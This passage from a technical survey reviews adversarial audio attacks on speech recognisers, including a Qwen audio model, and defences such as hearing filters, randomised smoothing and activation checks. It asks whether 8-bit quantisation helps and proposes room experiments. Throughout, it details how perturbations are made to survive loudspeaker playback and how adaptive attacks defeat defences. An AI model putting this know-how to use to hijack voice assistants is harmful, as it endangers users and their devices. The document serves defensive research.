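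For playback, the optimisation included random time shifts, noise and SpecAugment, a method that removes random frequency bands. Time shifts and noise were not enough to make the attack work through the air. Adding SpecAugment to the time shifts raised the success rate from 0% to 70%, and using all three raised it to 100%. Removing random bands probably spreads the perturbation's effect over many frequencies, so a loudspeaker with an uneven frequency response cannot destroy it.

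Sadasivan and colleagues then processed the "Hey Qwen" sound in ways that were not part of the optimisation. The table shows the attack's success rate on the original file and on the phone recording.

| Processing before the model | Original file | Recorded on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate × 0.8 | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate × 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
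| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

Playback alone and the two changes of sampling rate alone each left the attack's success rate at 100%. If their effects were independent, the attack should also have succeeded every time they were combined, but it never did. With noise reduction at full strength, independence would predict 70% success after playback, but the result was again 0%. So a perturbation that seems completely reliable in a room may tolerate little further alteration.

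The percentages come from ten random draws of the model's output rather than ten separate playbacks, so the table may describe one unlucky recording. The processing also differs greatly from 8-bit rounding. Changing the sampling rate by a fifth, for example, alters the signal much more than rounding activations does in a well-calibrated model. The milder noise-reduction settings, which are closer to a small disturbance, left the recorded attack fully effective.

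EnCodec stopped the attack almost completely. Like the other codec results, this does not carry over to a W8A8 model. Sadasivan and colleagues also did not optimise an attack against EnCodec, and they expect attackers to adapt. In Prescott and colleagues' tests, optimising the attack against the codecs removed much of their apparent protection. Sadasivan and colleagues give no figures for ordinary speech after each defence, so the effect of EnCodec at 1.5 kilobits per second on recognition of ordinary speech remains unknown.

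The study's untargeted attack plays noise over a user's speech. For 25 recorded sentences, the model's perplexity, a measure of how unsure it was of its own output, averaged 1.0 without noise, 3.0 with random noise and 14.1 with adversarial noise of a similar size. Telling the model to ignore background noise reduced the adversarial average only to 12.0. Rounding is less likely to disrupt this attack because it doesn't need to produce an exact output.

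### An analogy from adversarial patches

Research on adversarial patches in images offers an analogy for strong perturbations. A patch is a small, conspicuous square that an attacker adds to a picture, like a sticker on a real object. In *TriQDef*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026) used full-precision CIFAR-10 classifiers to make patches of 6 by 6 pixels, then applied the patches to quantised versions of the classifiers produced by quantisation-aware training. The table shows the attack's success rate for two kinds of patch, LAVAN and GAP.

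| Model and patch | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, LAVAN | 86.4% | 83.2% | 76.2% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-56, GAP | 84.4% | 56.7% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| VGG-16, LAVAN | 87.2% | 84.7% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| VGG-16, GAP | 95.7% | 64.2% | 52.0% | 48.9% |

LAVAN patches lost almost nothing at 8 bits, which supports shared tolerance. GAP patches lost about 30 percentage points, so large, conspicuous patches do not always transfer. On ResNet-56, most of GAP's loss came between 32 and 8 bits, and going down to 4 bits added only 2.5 points. If rounding noise were the cause, the coarser steps should have done more damage. Quantisation-aware training also changes the weights, which may explain much of the drop.

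A separate test with larger LAVAN patches of 8 by 8 pixels supports this explanation. The attack succeeded 88.2% of the time at full precision, 85.2% after 8-bit post-training quantisation and 81.6% after 8-bit quantisation-aware training. A W8A8 recogniser made by post-training quantisation may therefore offer even less protection than the first table suggests.

Guesmi and colleagues also found that patches transferred well between precisions even though the gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.05 between those of the full-precision and 5-bit models. Unrelated gradients are therefore poor evidence that attacks will fail to transfer, although *David and Goliath* used them as such evidence in favour of quantised networks.

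The analogy is limited because a patch replaces a few pixels, while a room-robust perturbation mixes with several seconds of speech or music. A patch also only has to change one label, whereas many attacks on recognisers have to produce a whole sentence.

### Room tests of small command models

Bhattacharya and colleagues came closest to testing quantisation in a room. They tested both quantised models and playback, but never together. The playback test used 128 one-second recordings of "stop", "off" and "no". One loudspeaker played the commands and another played the perturbations, to simulate an attacker interfering while someone is talking. Two microphones of different quality recorded the mixture.

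Each loudspeaker stood either next to the microphones or further away in the room. The perturbations came from the white-box FGSM attack and the black-box attack, in both targeted and untargeted versions. Bhattacharya and colleagues set the SNR to 15 dB, which they describe as sounding like low background noise.

The table shows how often the uncompressed waveform model misheard the commands, with no attack and under the untargeted FGSM attack.

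| Commands | Attack | Better microphone, no attack | Better microphone, attacked | Cheaper microphone, no attack | Cheaper microphone, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Distant | 9.2% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 30.5% |
| Distant | Distant | 35.2% | 79.7% | 61.6% | 85.9% |
| Near | Near | 9.2% | 59.4% | 15.6% | 85.9% |
| Distant | Near | 35.2% | 92.2% | 61.6% | 97.7% |

The attacker's and user's distances from the device mattered more than the microphone. A distant attacker did limited damage to a command spoken close to the device, while a nearby attacker could block almost every distant command. But the cheaper microphone had a 61.6% error rate on distant commands even without an attack, so only part of the 97.7% error rate under attack is due to the perturbation. The study does not report playing ordinary noise at the same volume, which would show how much of the damage required an adversarial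 signal.

Targeted attacks were much weaker, producing the attacker's chosen command between 0% and 34% of the time, depending on the model, microphone and position. The rates were highest when the attack was played near the microphone and the commands came from farther away. It is therefore much easier for an attacker to make a device unusable than to control it.

The room test also included a log-mel model and robust, low-rank versions of both the waveform and log-mel models. Robust training helped in some positions and harmed in others. With both loudspeakers at a distance and the better microphone, it reduced the waveform model's error under the black-box attack from 60.2% to 39.1%, but with the attack nearby and the commands at a distance, it raised the error from 83.6% to 94.5%. With the cheaper microphone, robust training halved the error on distant commands without an attack, from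 61.6% to 30.2%, so some of its benefit under attack may come from handling poor recordings better.

Bhattacharya and colleagues report no results for a quantised model when the audio is played in a room. The room perturbations could also be 100 times as large as those in their 8-bit test on files, so we can't assume that the 8-bit model, which was more fragile in that test, would also be more fragile during playback.

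### The missing test

A search of preprints found no test of a quantised recogniser against attacks played in a real room. This is the main gap in the evidence, because quantised recognisers often run on devices that take their input from a microphone.

The missing experiment would add little work to existing room tests. A researcher could play each adversarial sound once, save the microphone's recording, and run it through both the floating-point recogniser and its W8A8 copy. Any difference in their results would then come from the model rather than a change in the room. Also running the original files through both models would give the four success rates needed to distinguish shared tolerance from accumulation.

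The test should include perturbations at several volumes, since quiet ones that barely work in the room are the most likely to fail after rounding. It should also include clean speech and ordinary noise played at the same volume, to separate the effect of the attack from that of a poor recording. The attacker should optimise the perturbations for simulated rooms and the model's rounding together, using expectation over transformation (EOT) for the rooms and the straight-through estimator for the rounding.

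## Defences built on knowledge of hearing and of rooms

An acoustically-aware defence uses knowledge of how people hear sound, how sound travels through a room, or how equipment plays and records it. Ordinary 8-bit rounding sets its step size only from the range of the numbers in a layer, so it treats an inaudible hiss the same way as a faint consonant that a listener needs. A defence that separated the two might remove more of the perturbation and less of the speech. Researchers have tested several acoustically-aware defences on speech, but none of the tests below used a recogniser with 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8).

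### Deleting inaudible sound

The psychoacoustic attack hides its perturbation below the masking threshold. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, defended against it by deleting everything below that threshold before the recogniser received the recording. They aimed to force attackers to use perturbations that people would notice, rather than to stop every attack, because someone who can add any sound can always play the command itself.

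Dompteur is a modified version of Kaldi, the recogniser that Schönherr and colleagues attacked in rooms. It splits the recording into short frames and frequencies, computes the masking threshold with the hearing model from the MPEG-1 audio standard, and applies

T(n, k) = S(n, k) if the level of S(n, k) is above H(n, k) + Φ, and 0 otherwise

S(n, k) is the component of the sound at frequency k in frame n, H(n, k) is the threshold there in decibels, and Φ is an adjustable margin. With Φ = 0, the filter deletes only sounds that are inaudible according to the hearing model. With Φ = 12 dB, it also deletes faint audible sounds, with up to four times the amplitude of the quietest audible one. A second filter discards frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

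Eisenhofer and colleagues trained each version from scratch on 81 hours of newspaper text read aloud and passed through the same filters. Without retraining, putting the hearing filter in front of ordinary Kaldi raised the word error rate (WER) on clean speech from 5.90% to 8.74%, so Kaldi had relied partly on sounds that people cannot hear. The retrained model had a WER of 6.10% with the filter on and 6.33% with it off.

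Accuracy falls as the margin Φ grows. With both filters, the word error rate (WER) was 6.10% at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14. The band limits alone lowered the WER to 5.55%, but this was the best of many combinations tested on only 333 sentences, so the improvement could be chance.

### Attacks that take the hearing filter into account

The original psychoacoustic attack never succeeded against Dompteur, because the filter deletes the part of the sound that the attack uses. Eisenhofer and colleagues then included both filters in the attacker's optimisation. This adaptive attack was white-box and targeted, and used audio files. The goal was for Dompteur to transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". For each recording, the table shows the quietest successful perturbation across four learning rates, which set how far each optimisation step moves.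 A lower segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a louder perturbation.

| System under attack | Successful attacks | Segmental SNR, average | Segmental SNR, quietest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, ordinary attack | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB | 14.4 dB |
| Kaldi, psychoacoustic attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB | 18.5 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB | 10.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB | 5.5 dB |
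| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB | 3.2 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB | −13.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – | – |

The paper's main claim is that Dompteur forces an attacker to add 24.33 dB of noise on average. That figure is the difference between the psychoacoustic attack on Kaldi and the attack at Φ = 12, so it is based on only two successful recordings. At Φ = 6, where 46 attacks succeeded, the difference is 13.4 dB, still far more than the 1 to 2 dB that Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP) forced an informed attacker to add.

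The attacker's search may also have been too weak at the larger margins. If the hearing filter's threshold is 35 dB, it deletes a component at 34 dB and leaves one at 36 dB unchanged, so a small perturbation can restore a whole component. The attack set the gradient of every deleted component to zero, so the optimiser had no information about this effect. At Φ = 6, attacks with the lowest learning rate succeeded on 10 recordings and those with the highest on 43, possibly because larger steps can carry a component across the threshold by accident. An attack that used a smoother approximation of the filter's cutoff might find quieter perturbations, and perhaps some at Φ = 14.

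Narrowing the frequency band was much less effective. With the hearing filter off, attacks succeeded on 18 of 20 recordings when the band was 300 to 7,000 Hz and on 11 of 20 when it was 300 to 3,000 Hz. The successful perturbations were about equally loud, at 7.8 and 7.3 dB, because the attacker moved them inside the remaining band.

In a listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of original and attacked recordings. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that the attacks on Dompteur were clearly audible. For speech, the type of recording explained about 82% of the variation in ratings, but the comparison included the untouched original and a deliberately degraded version, and those two alone would produce a large effect. The listeners were also paying attention to quality, which makes noise easier to notice than it would be in a busy kitchen.

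### When the attack is already audible

An attack made for playback through a loudspeaker might pass through a hearing filter with little change. Schönherr and colleagues' room attacks on Kaldi, made without hearing limits, had segmental SNRs of 3.2 to 7.7 dB. Successful file attacks against Dompteur at Φ = 0 averaged 3.4 dB. Getting past the filter therefore takes a perturbation about as loud as one that works in a room.

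A larger margin would still help, but a margin of 12 dB would delete more of the user's speech in a room, because the faint parts of distant speech lie closer to the background noise and the threshold. A loud perturbation also raises the masking threshold around it, so the filter could delete the user's speech and keep the attack. These points are inferences. Eisenhofer and colleagues expect room attacks to need so much distortion that a smaller margin might be enough, but they did not play any recordings aloud.

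### A low-pass filter against 8-bit sound

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, compared a low-pass filter with mu-law coding, an 8-bit form of waveform quantisation from telephony. They attacked Whisper's smallest English model with a muting clip of the kind that Raina and colleagues devised, limited to 0.005 of full volume, or about 164 units on the 16-bit scale. The filter weakened the attack most when it removed frequencies above about 6,500 to 7,000 Hz, while mu-law coding did not weaken it at all.

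Mu-law coding uses fine steps for quiet samples and coarse steps for loud ones. By this report's own calculation, its steps are about 6 units wide near silence and 13 at the clip's peak, so it would preserve the clip well. Evenly spaced 8-bit rounding would round every sample with an amplitude below 128 units to zero. Wong and Shen's formulas don't include rounding, so their test may have compressed and restored the sound without quantising it.

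*Beyond Waveform Robustness* also found that a low-pass filter blocked muting clips, reducing Whisper-small's WER from 99.5% to 7.5%. Neither test used clips optimised to survive the filter. The attacks on Dompteur suggest that an informed attacker would move the adversarial sound below the cutoff.

### Adding noise and voting on the words

Randomised smoothing adds random noise that is much stronger than the expected perturbation, runs the model several times and combines the answers. If the noise is strong enough, the noisy versions of a clean and an attacked recording become hard to tell apart. But in speech recognition, the noise also makes the words harder to recognise.

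Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, adapted randomised smoothing to whole sentences. Choosing the most common transcript does not work, because 100 noisy copies of one recording typically give 100 different transcripts. They used ROVER instead, which lines up the transcripts in time and takes a vote on each word. For example, "turn the light off", "turn a lights off" and "burn the lights off" combine into "turn the lights off", although none of the three is correct.

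They tested two ways of coping with the noise. One is to train the recogniser further on noisy speech. The other is to leave the recogniser unchanged and clean the recording with a speech-enhancement filter, which estimates how much of each frequency is speech. The table shows results for DeepSpeech2, a CTC model, on 100 LibriSpeech recordings under a white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. The noise level is relative to full volume, and all the audio stayed in digital form.

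| Defence | WER on clean speech | SNR of the attack | WER against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB | 0% |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB | 3% |
| Noise of 0.01, retrained | 11% | 14 dB | 8% |
| Noise of 0.01, enhancement filter | 17% | 10 dB | 4% |
| Noise of 0.02, retrained | 14% | 8 dB | 6% |
| Noise of 0.02, enhancement filter | 31% | 5 dB | 6% |

The attacker knew about Olivier and Raj's defence, averaged gradients over 16 random draws, and used the straight-through estimator for the enhancement filter. The attack still produced most of the target words, but with the stronger noise and retraining it needed a perturbation about nine times as large in amplitude. The word error rate against the true sentences was 100% throughout, so the defence made attacks louder but did not recover the user's command when they succeeded.

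Noise of 0.02 is about 655 units on the 16-bit scale, or nine times the typical error from rounding the waveform to 8 bits. This roughly indicates how much disturbance a defence needs before an informed attacker must make the attack much louder, and why 8-bit rounding is unlikely to have the same effect.

The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the noisy recogniser stays within a chosen WER of a sentence with probability p, where p is above one half. It will still do so more than half the time for any perturbation shorter than

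R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function (unrelated to Dompteur's margin). With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.99, R is 0.047. Spread over the 80,000 samples of a five-second recording, this is a root-mean-square change of about 5 units, or 50 dB below speech at 1,640 units. By this original calculation, the guarantee covers only perturbations far quieter than those in the table. Estimating p reliably would also take thousands of runs for each recording.

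Olivier and Raj did not test the defence against attacks played through a loudspeaker. With the stronger noise and retraining, it forces attackers to lower the SNR to 8 dB. Yakura and Sakuma's attacks on music worked through a loudspeaker at SNRs between 0.2 and 14.6 dB, so some room attacks may already be loud enough to overcome this defence, although the two studies used different recognisers and background sounds.

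### Denoisers as a new target

A device that listens across a room often cleans the recording with a neural denoiser before transcribing it. This step may not protect against adversarial perturbations, because attackers can target the denoiser itself. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) made four public denoisers (Demucs, FullSubNet+, FRCRN and MP-SENet) output speech that nobody could understand.

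The white-box, untargeted attack used projected gradient descent (PGD) to lower a standard measure of intelligibility. After every step, it reduced the perturbation to at least 12 dB below the masking threshold. The attack worked on noisy and echoing recordings and on nearly silent ones. FullSubNet+ resisted best, but only because its gradients grew so large that the optimisation became unstable. Another kind of attack might avoid this instability.

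In one study, 15 audio researchers understood almost none of the words in what the other three denoisers produced from attacked input, although the input itself was intelligible. When asked to match a recording to its clean or attacked version, they were right 59% of the time, not significantly better than guessing.

Schwarzer and colleagues then simulated playback by filtering the speech, the background noise and the perturbation with the same room impulse response, using both simulated and recorded responses. The attack still defeated every denoiser except FullSubNet+, but the researchers had to relax the hearing limit to 6 dB below the threshold, and some crackling became audible.

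The simulation made the attack easier by giving the attacker the room's impulse response and the user's exact words in advance. It also left out automatic gain, loudspeaker distortion and codec compression. Perturbations transferred poorly between denoisers, and a single perturbation applied to many utterances had little effect. Attempts to make a denoiser output a chosen sentence improved the automatic scores, but listeners could barely hear the target. Adding random noise gave some protection, but only at levels that also harmed normal denoising.

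A developer who puts a denoiser in front of a W8A8 recogniser therefore has to include the denoiser in the attack test. Quantising the denoiser too would add rounding for the attacker to approximate, but no result here indicates that this would protect it.

### Training on simulated rooms

A developer can also train a recogniser on speech filtered through many room impulse responses. Attackers use the same principle when they average a perturbation over rooms. This training can make the recogniser more accurate on distant speech, so the developer can better tolerate the accuracy lost to other defences, but it does not by itself make the model resistant to perturbations.

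Demucs was trained to remove echo as well as noise, while the other three denoisers leave the echo in. It was about as easy to attack as FRCRN, so this training gave it no obvious advantage. The evidence is indirect, because the models also differ in other ways and none of them transcribes speech.

Training on attacked recordings helps more, at least against similar attacks. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, one form of adversarial training reduced the WER of Whisper-small under PGD from 61.1% to 8.7%, while adding only one percentage point of error on clean speech. The attacker made these perturbations for the original model and did not adapt them to the retrained one. A developer could pass attacked recordings through simulated rooms, so that the model trains on perturbations as a microphone would record them. This combination is a proposal, and testing it would require rooms that neither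 the developer nor the attacker had used for training.

### Several microphones and signs of a loudspeaker

Several microphones can reveal where a sound comes from. The following calculation is original to this report and ignores echoes. Suppose two microphones are 10 centimetres apart, the user speaks from straight ahead, and a loudspeaker plays the perturbation from 30 degrees to the side. The user's voice reaches both microphones together, while the perturbation reaches one about 0.15 milliseconds before the other. Averaging the two signals leaves the voice unchanged. Averaging also cancels the perturbation completely at 3,430 Hz, where the delay is half a cycle, but reduces it by only about 10% at 1,000 Hz.

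More microphones, spaced further apart, would separate the sounds better. Echoes would weaken the effect, because part of the perturbation would also arrive from the user's direction. An attacker who knows the layout can include the averaging in the optimisation, since it is a simple linear operation, or can concentrate the perturbation at low frequencies. If one loudspeaker plays both the speech and the perturbation, the device cannot separate them by direction.

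In that case, the device could check whether the speech came from a loudspeaker. Small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies poorly, and a recording made in one room and played in another carries the echoes of both. A voice assistant could refuse to unlock a door when it detects these signs, even if it cannot tell whether the recording is adversarial. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, the speaker verification paper mentioned earlier, models how devices change a recording, and a similar model could produce training examples for such a detector.

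Playback detection could miss some attacks and would block legitimate users, such as people who speak through a communication aid. A perturbation played alongside a live speaker leaves the natural voice in the recording, which could confuse the detector. A determined attacker could also use a better loudspeaker or optimise against the detector's score. Bhattacharya and colleagues recorded their room attacks with two microphones but did not combine the signals, so their results cannot show how much either method would help.

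### Checking activations for signs of an attack

Other defences use the model's internal activations. Xu, Yu and Chen (2019), in *LanCe*, suggest that adversarial inputs produce unusual activation patterns even when the output looks normal. Their method is meant to defend small devices against physical attacks and needs only one run of the network.

For each possible command, LanCe stores the average activations of the last convolutional layer on ordinary recordings. When the network recognises a command, LanCe compares the new activations f with the stored ones g for that command:

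D = 1 − correlation(f, g)

The correlation is 1 if the two patterns rise and fall together, whatever their overall size. If the stored pattern is (0, 1, 2, 5), a recording that gives (0, 2, 4, 10) has D = 0. A perturbation that strongly activates the first unit and gives (5, 1, 2, 5) raises D to 0.70. In early trials, D was usually below 0.1 for ordinary recordings and above 0.18 for adversarial ones. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.11 for the main test.

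LanCe detected more than 92% of attacks of four types on a network that recognises single spoken commands. It then suppressed the six activations most typical of the wrong command to recover the true one, which raised average accuracy on attacked recordings from 8% to 85.8%. The process took 521 milliseconds, compared with 1,813 for temporal dependency and 1,246 for noise flooding.

These results do not show that the defence works in a room. The audio attacks were standard digital ones, and Xu and colleagues do not describe playing them through a loudspeaker. They also do not report a false-alarm rate for ordinary speech. Echoes and background noise would change the activations of clean commands too, and the gap between 0.1 and 0.18 leaves little margin for such changes. An attacker who knew about the defence could add D to the optimisation and search for a perturbation that also matches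 the stored pattern. Xu and colleagues did not test such an attack.

A recogniser that transcribes sentences has no single command to look up, so a developer would have to store patterns for tokens or short sounds. These vary more with the speaker and the neighbouring words.

### An attack that sounds like speech

Most of these defences assume that a perturbation is something added to speech. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* changes the speech itself. A pretrained network called WavLM converts the recording into features that describe how it sounds, and the attack adds a perturbation δ to these features. A vocoder then turns the result back into a waveform:

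x_adv = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖E(x)‖

E is the feature network and V is the vocoder, and both stay fixed during the attack. Over 50 steps, the attack searches for the δ that makes the correct transcript least likely. It also penalises sudden jumps in the features and extra energy above 6,000 Hz, both of which would make the speech sound unnatural. The attack is untargeted, so it aims to cause errors rather than produce a particular transcript.

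The attacker optimised all the audio files on an unprotected Whisper-small and then submitted them to defended versions. The table shows the WER against the true sentences on LibriSpeech. AudioPure uses a diffusion model, a type of generative network, to clean the recording.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Muting clip | Feature-vocoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
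| Adversarial training | 5.7% | 8.7% | 30.3% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 7.6% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 6.8% | 70.9% |

The defences worked well against PGD and the muting clip but barely affected the feature-vocoder attack. WaveGuard did best, although VMI-FGSM was almost as successful against it. The attacker did not need to know about any of these defences, so a version adapted to them could be even stronger.

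Resynthesis alone did not cause the errors. When the researchers removed the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser, the WER was only 6.6%. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of clean and attacked speech to be indistinguishable, and their transcripts of the attacked speech had a WER of 5.5%. A hearing filter would remove little of this attack, because the changes are in the audible speech.

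The attack also worked in a real room. The researchers played 100 sentences through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The WER was 7.5% for clean speech and 78.2% for attacked speech. The test was small, with three speakers, one playback volume and no other attack for comparison. The result still weakens the idea that an attack must become obviously noisy to work in a room, at least if the attacker only wants to spoil the transcript.

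### Combining these defences with a W8A8 model

The table separates what researchers have tested from what remains a proposal, and lists what a W8A8 version would require.

| Part | Evidence against adversarial audio | Requirement for W8A8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing filter | Files, adaptive attack | Retraining on filtered speech |
| Noise and voting | Files, adaptive attack | About 16 runs per recording |
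| Activation check | Digital attacks, none adaptive | New reference patterns from the quantised model |
| Training on simulated rooms | Proposal | Room training before or during quantisation |
| Several microphones, playback detection | Proposal | Enough computing power for the extra processing |
| Step sizes based on hearing | Proposal | A quantised stage that still represents frequencies |

Some of these requirements conflict with the reasons for quantising. Olivier and Raj's defence usually runs the model 16 times, which would cancel the entire saving that Nagel and colleagues estimate for 8-bit matrix multiplication. The activation check would need much less computation. If a layer uses one step size and no offset, LanCe's correlation can use the stored integers directly, because multiplying all the activations by the same number does not change it.

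The recordings used to calibrate static quantisation should include distant, echoing speech as well as close, clean speech. In a layer whose activations scale with the input volume, a voice 12 dB quieter than the calibration speech would use only 64 of the 256 quantisation levels, which is equivalent to 6-bit activations. Dynamic quantisation would adapt to the quieter voice, but a single loud sound could enlarge the step size for the rest of the recording.

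The upper limit of the quantisation grid might also offer some protection. In a test on images, Xu and colleagues generated patterns to excite a network's units as strongly as possible. Patterns constrained to look natural produced an average activation of 3.5, compared with 110 for unconstrained patterns. A grid that ends just above the values for ordinary speech would clip such extreme activations. An attacker could respond by raising many activations moderately, so a developer would need to test the defence against an attack that accounts for the clipping.

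Step sizes could also follow the masking threshold, as they do in perceptual codecs. Evenly spread rounding errors have an average power of s²/12, where s is the step size, so the noise stays at or below a threshold power θ if the step size is at most √(12θ). If the threshold in one frequency band is 20 dB below the speech, the noise can have at most a tenth of the speech's root-mean-square amplitude, which permits steps of up to 0.35 times the speech amplitude. A threshold 26 dB below the speech would halve the largest permitted step.

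Quantisation steps based on the hearing threshold would not erase a perturbation hidden below the same threshold. Such a perturbation can have as much power as the rounding noise, but its effects can add up in the next layer while the rounding errors mostly cancel, as in the earlier worked example. The steps might therefore work better alongside Dompteur's filter, which sets the quietest components to zero, than in place of it.

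This kind of rounding belongs at the input, where each number still represents a frequency band. Deeper activations mix many frequencies, so they have no masking threshold. Many recognisers use the logarithm of the energy in each band, which requires a different calculation. If 8-bit features cover a range of 80 dB, each step is 0.31 dB. A perturbation 20 dB below the speech in a band can raise the band's level by up to 0.83 dB, almost three steps. One 35 dB below can raise it by up to 0.15 dB, about half a step. Coarser features would disrupt more perturbations, but the developer would have to retrain the recogniser and check that it can still distinguish faint consonants.

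Changing the precision at random, as PVP does, raises a similar problem for distant speech. A format that hardly affects close speech may cause more errors when the voice is already hard to recognise. The developer should therefore use recordings from several distances to choose the set of formats and any threshold for disagreement. Letting the device use finer steps whenever speech sounds distant would be risky, because an attacker could add echo to make it choose the format that suits the attack.

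### A test across formats, rooms and attackers

One experiment could show whether W8A8 rounding helps in a room and whether an acoustically-aware defence adds to it. It would vary three things:

| Number format | Sound path | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | File | Only the FP32 model |
| 8-bit weights, floating-point activations | Simulated room | The format, but not the step sizes |
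| W8A8 | Real room | The complete quantised model |

Testing the middle format would separate the effect of rounding weights from the effect of rounding activations. An attacker who does not know the step sizes would average over several plausible quantised copies. For the two room conditions, every attacker should also optimise over simulated rooms. The researcher could then repeat the experiment with a hearing filter or another defence, and the most informed attacker would include that defence in the optimisation.

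The three levels of knowledge are the same for the FP32 model, so only 21 of the 27 conditions are distinct. The score should include the WER against both the true sentence, such as "turn the lights off", and the attacker's target, such as "open the front door".

| Output | WER, true sentence | WER, attacker's target |
|---|---|---|
| open the front floor | 75% | 25% |
| turn the light off | 25% | 75% |
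| thank you | 100% | 100% |

The attack has nearly succeeded in the first case, and the device has nearly recovered the command in the second. In the third, the defence has stopped the attacker without helping the user. All three would count as failed attacks under a single success rate.

The number of recordings matters because the expected effect is small. To tell a success rate of 50% from one of 40%, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each condition needs about

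n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

trials, or about 390 with a slightly more exact formula. This is an original calculation. With 50 recordings per condition, as in the Dompteur test, a researcher could reliably detect only a drop from 50% to about 24%. The trials should also use different recordings. Playing one perturbation 390 times would measure how reliable that perturbation is, not how well the defence works in general.

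All three formats can share one set of perturbations made on the FP32 model, and each quantised format needs two more, so the researcher would have to play five sets of 390 recordings. At ten seconds per recording, this would take a manageable five and a half hours or so in each room. Making the perturbations would be harder, because Protopopov's strongest attack took 11.5 hours for one recording. At that rate, a single set would take 187 days on one machine.

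Running the same recordings through two formats can reduce this work, because the researcher can compare the results recording by recording. If 12% of attacks succeed only on the FP32 model and 2% succeed only on the W8A8 model, the overall difference is still ten percentage points, but about 110 recordings would be enough to detect it. This saving applies to perturbations made on the FP32 model. If the attacker makes a new perturbation for each format, the results may agree less closely, and using the full 390 recordings would be safer.
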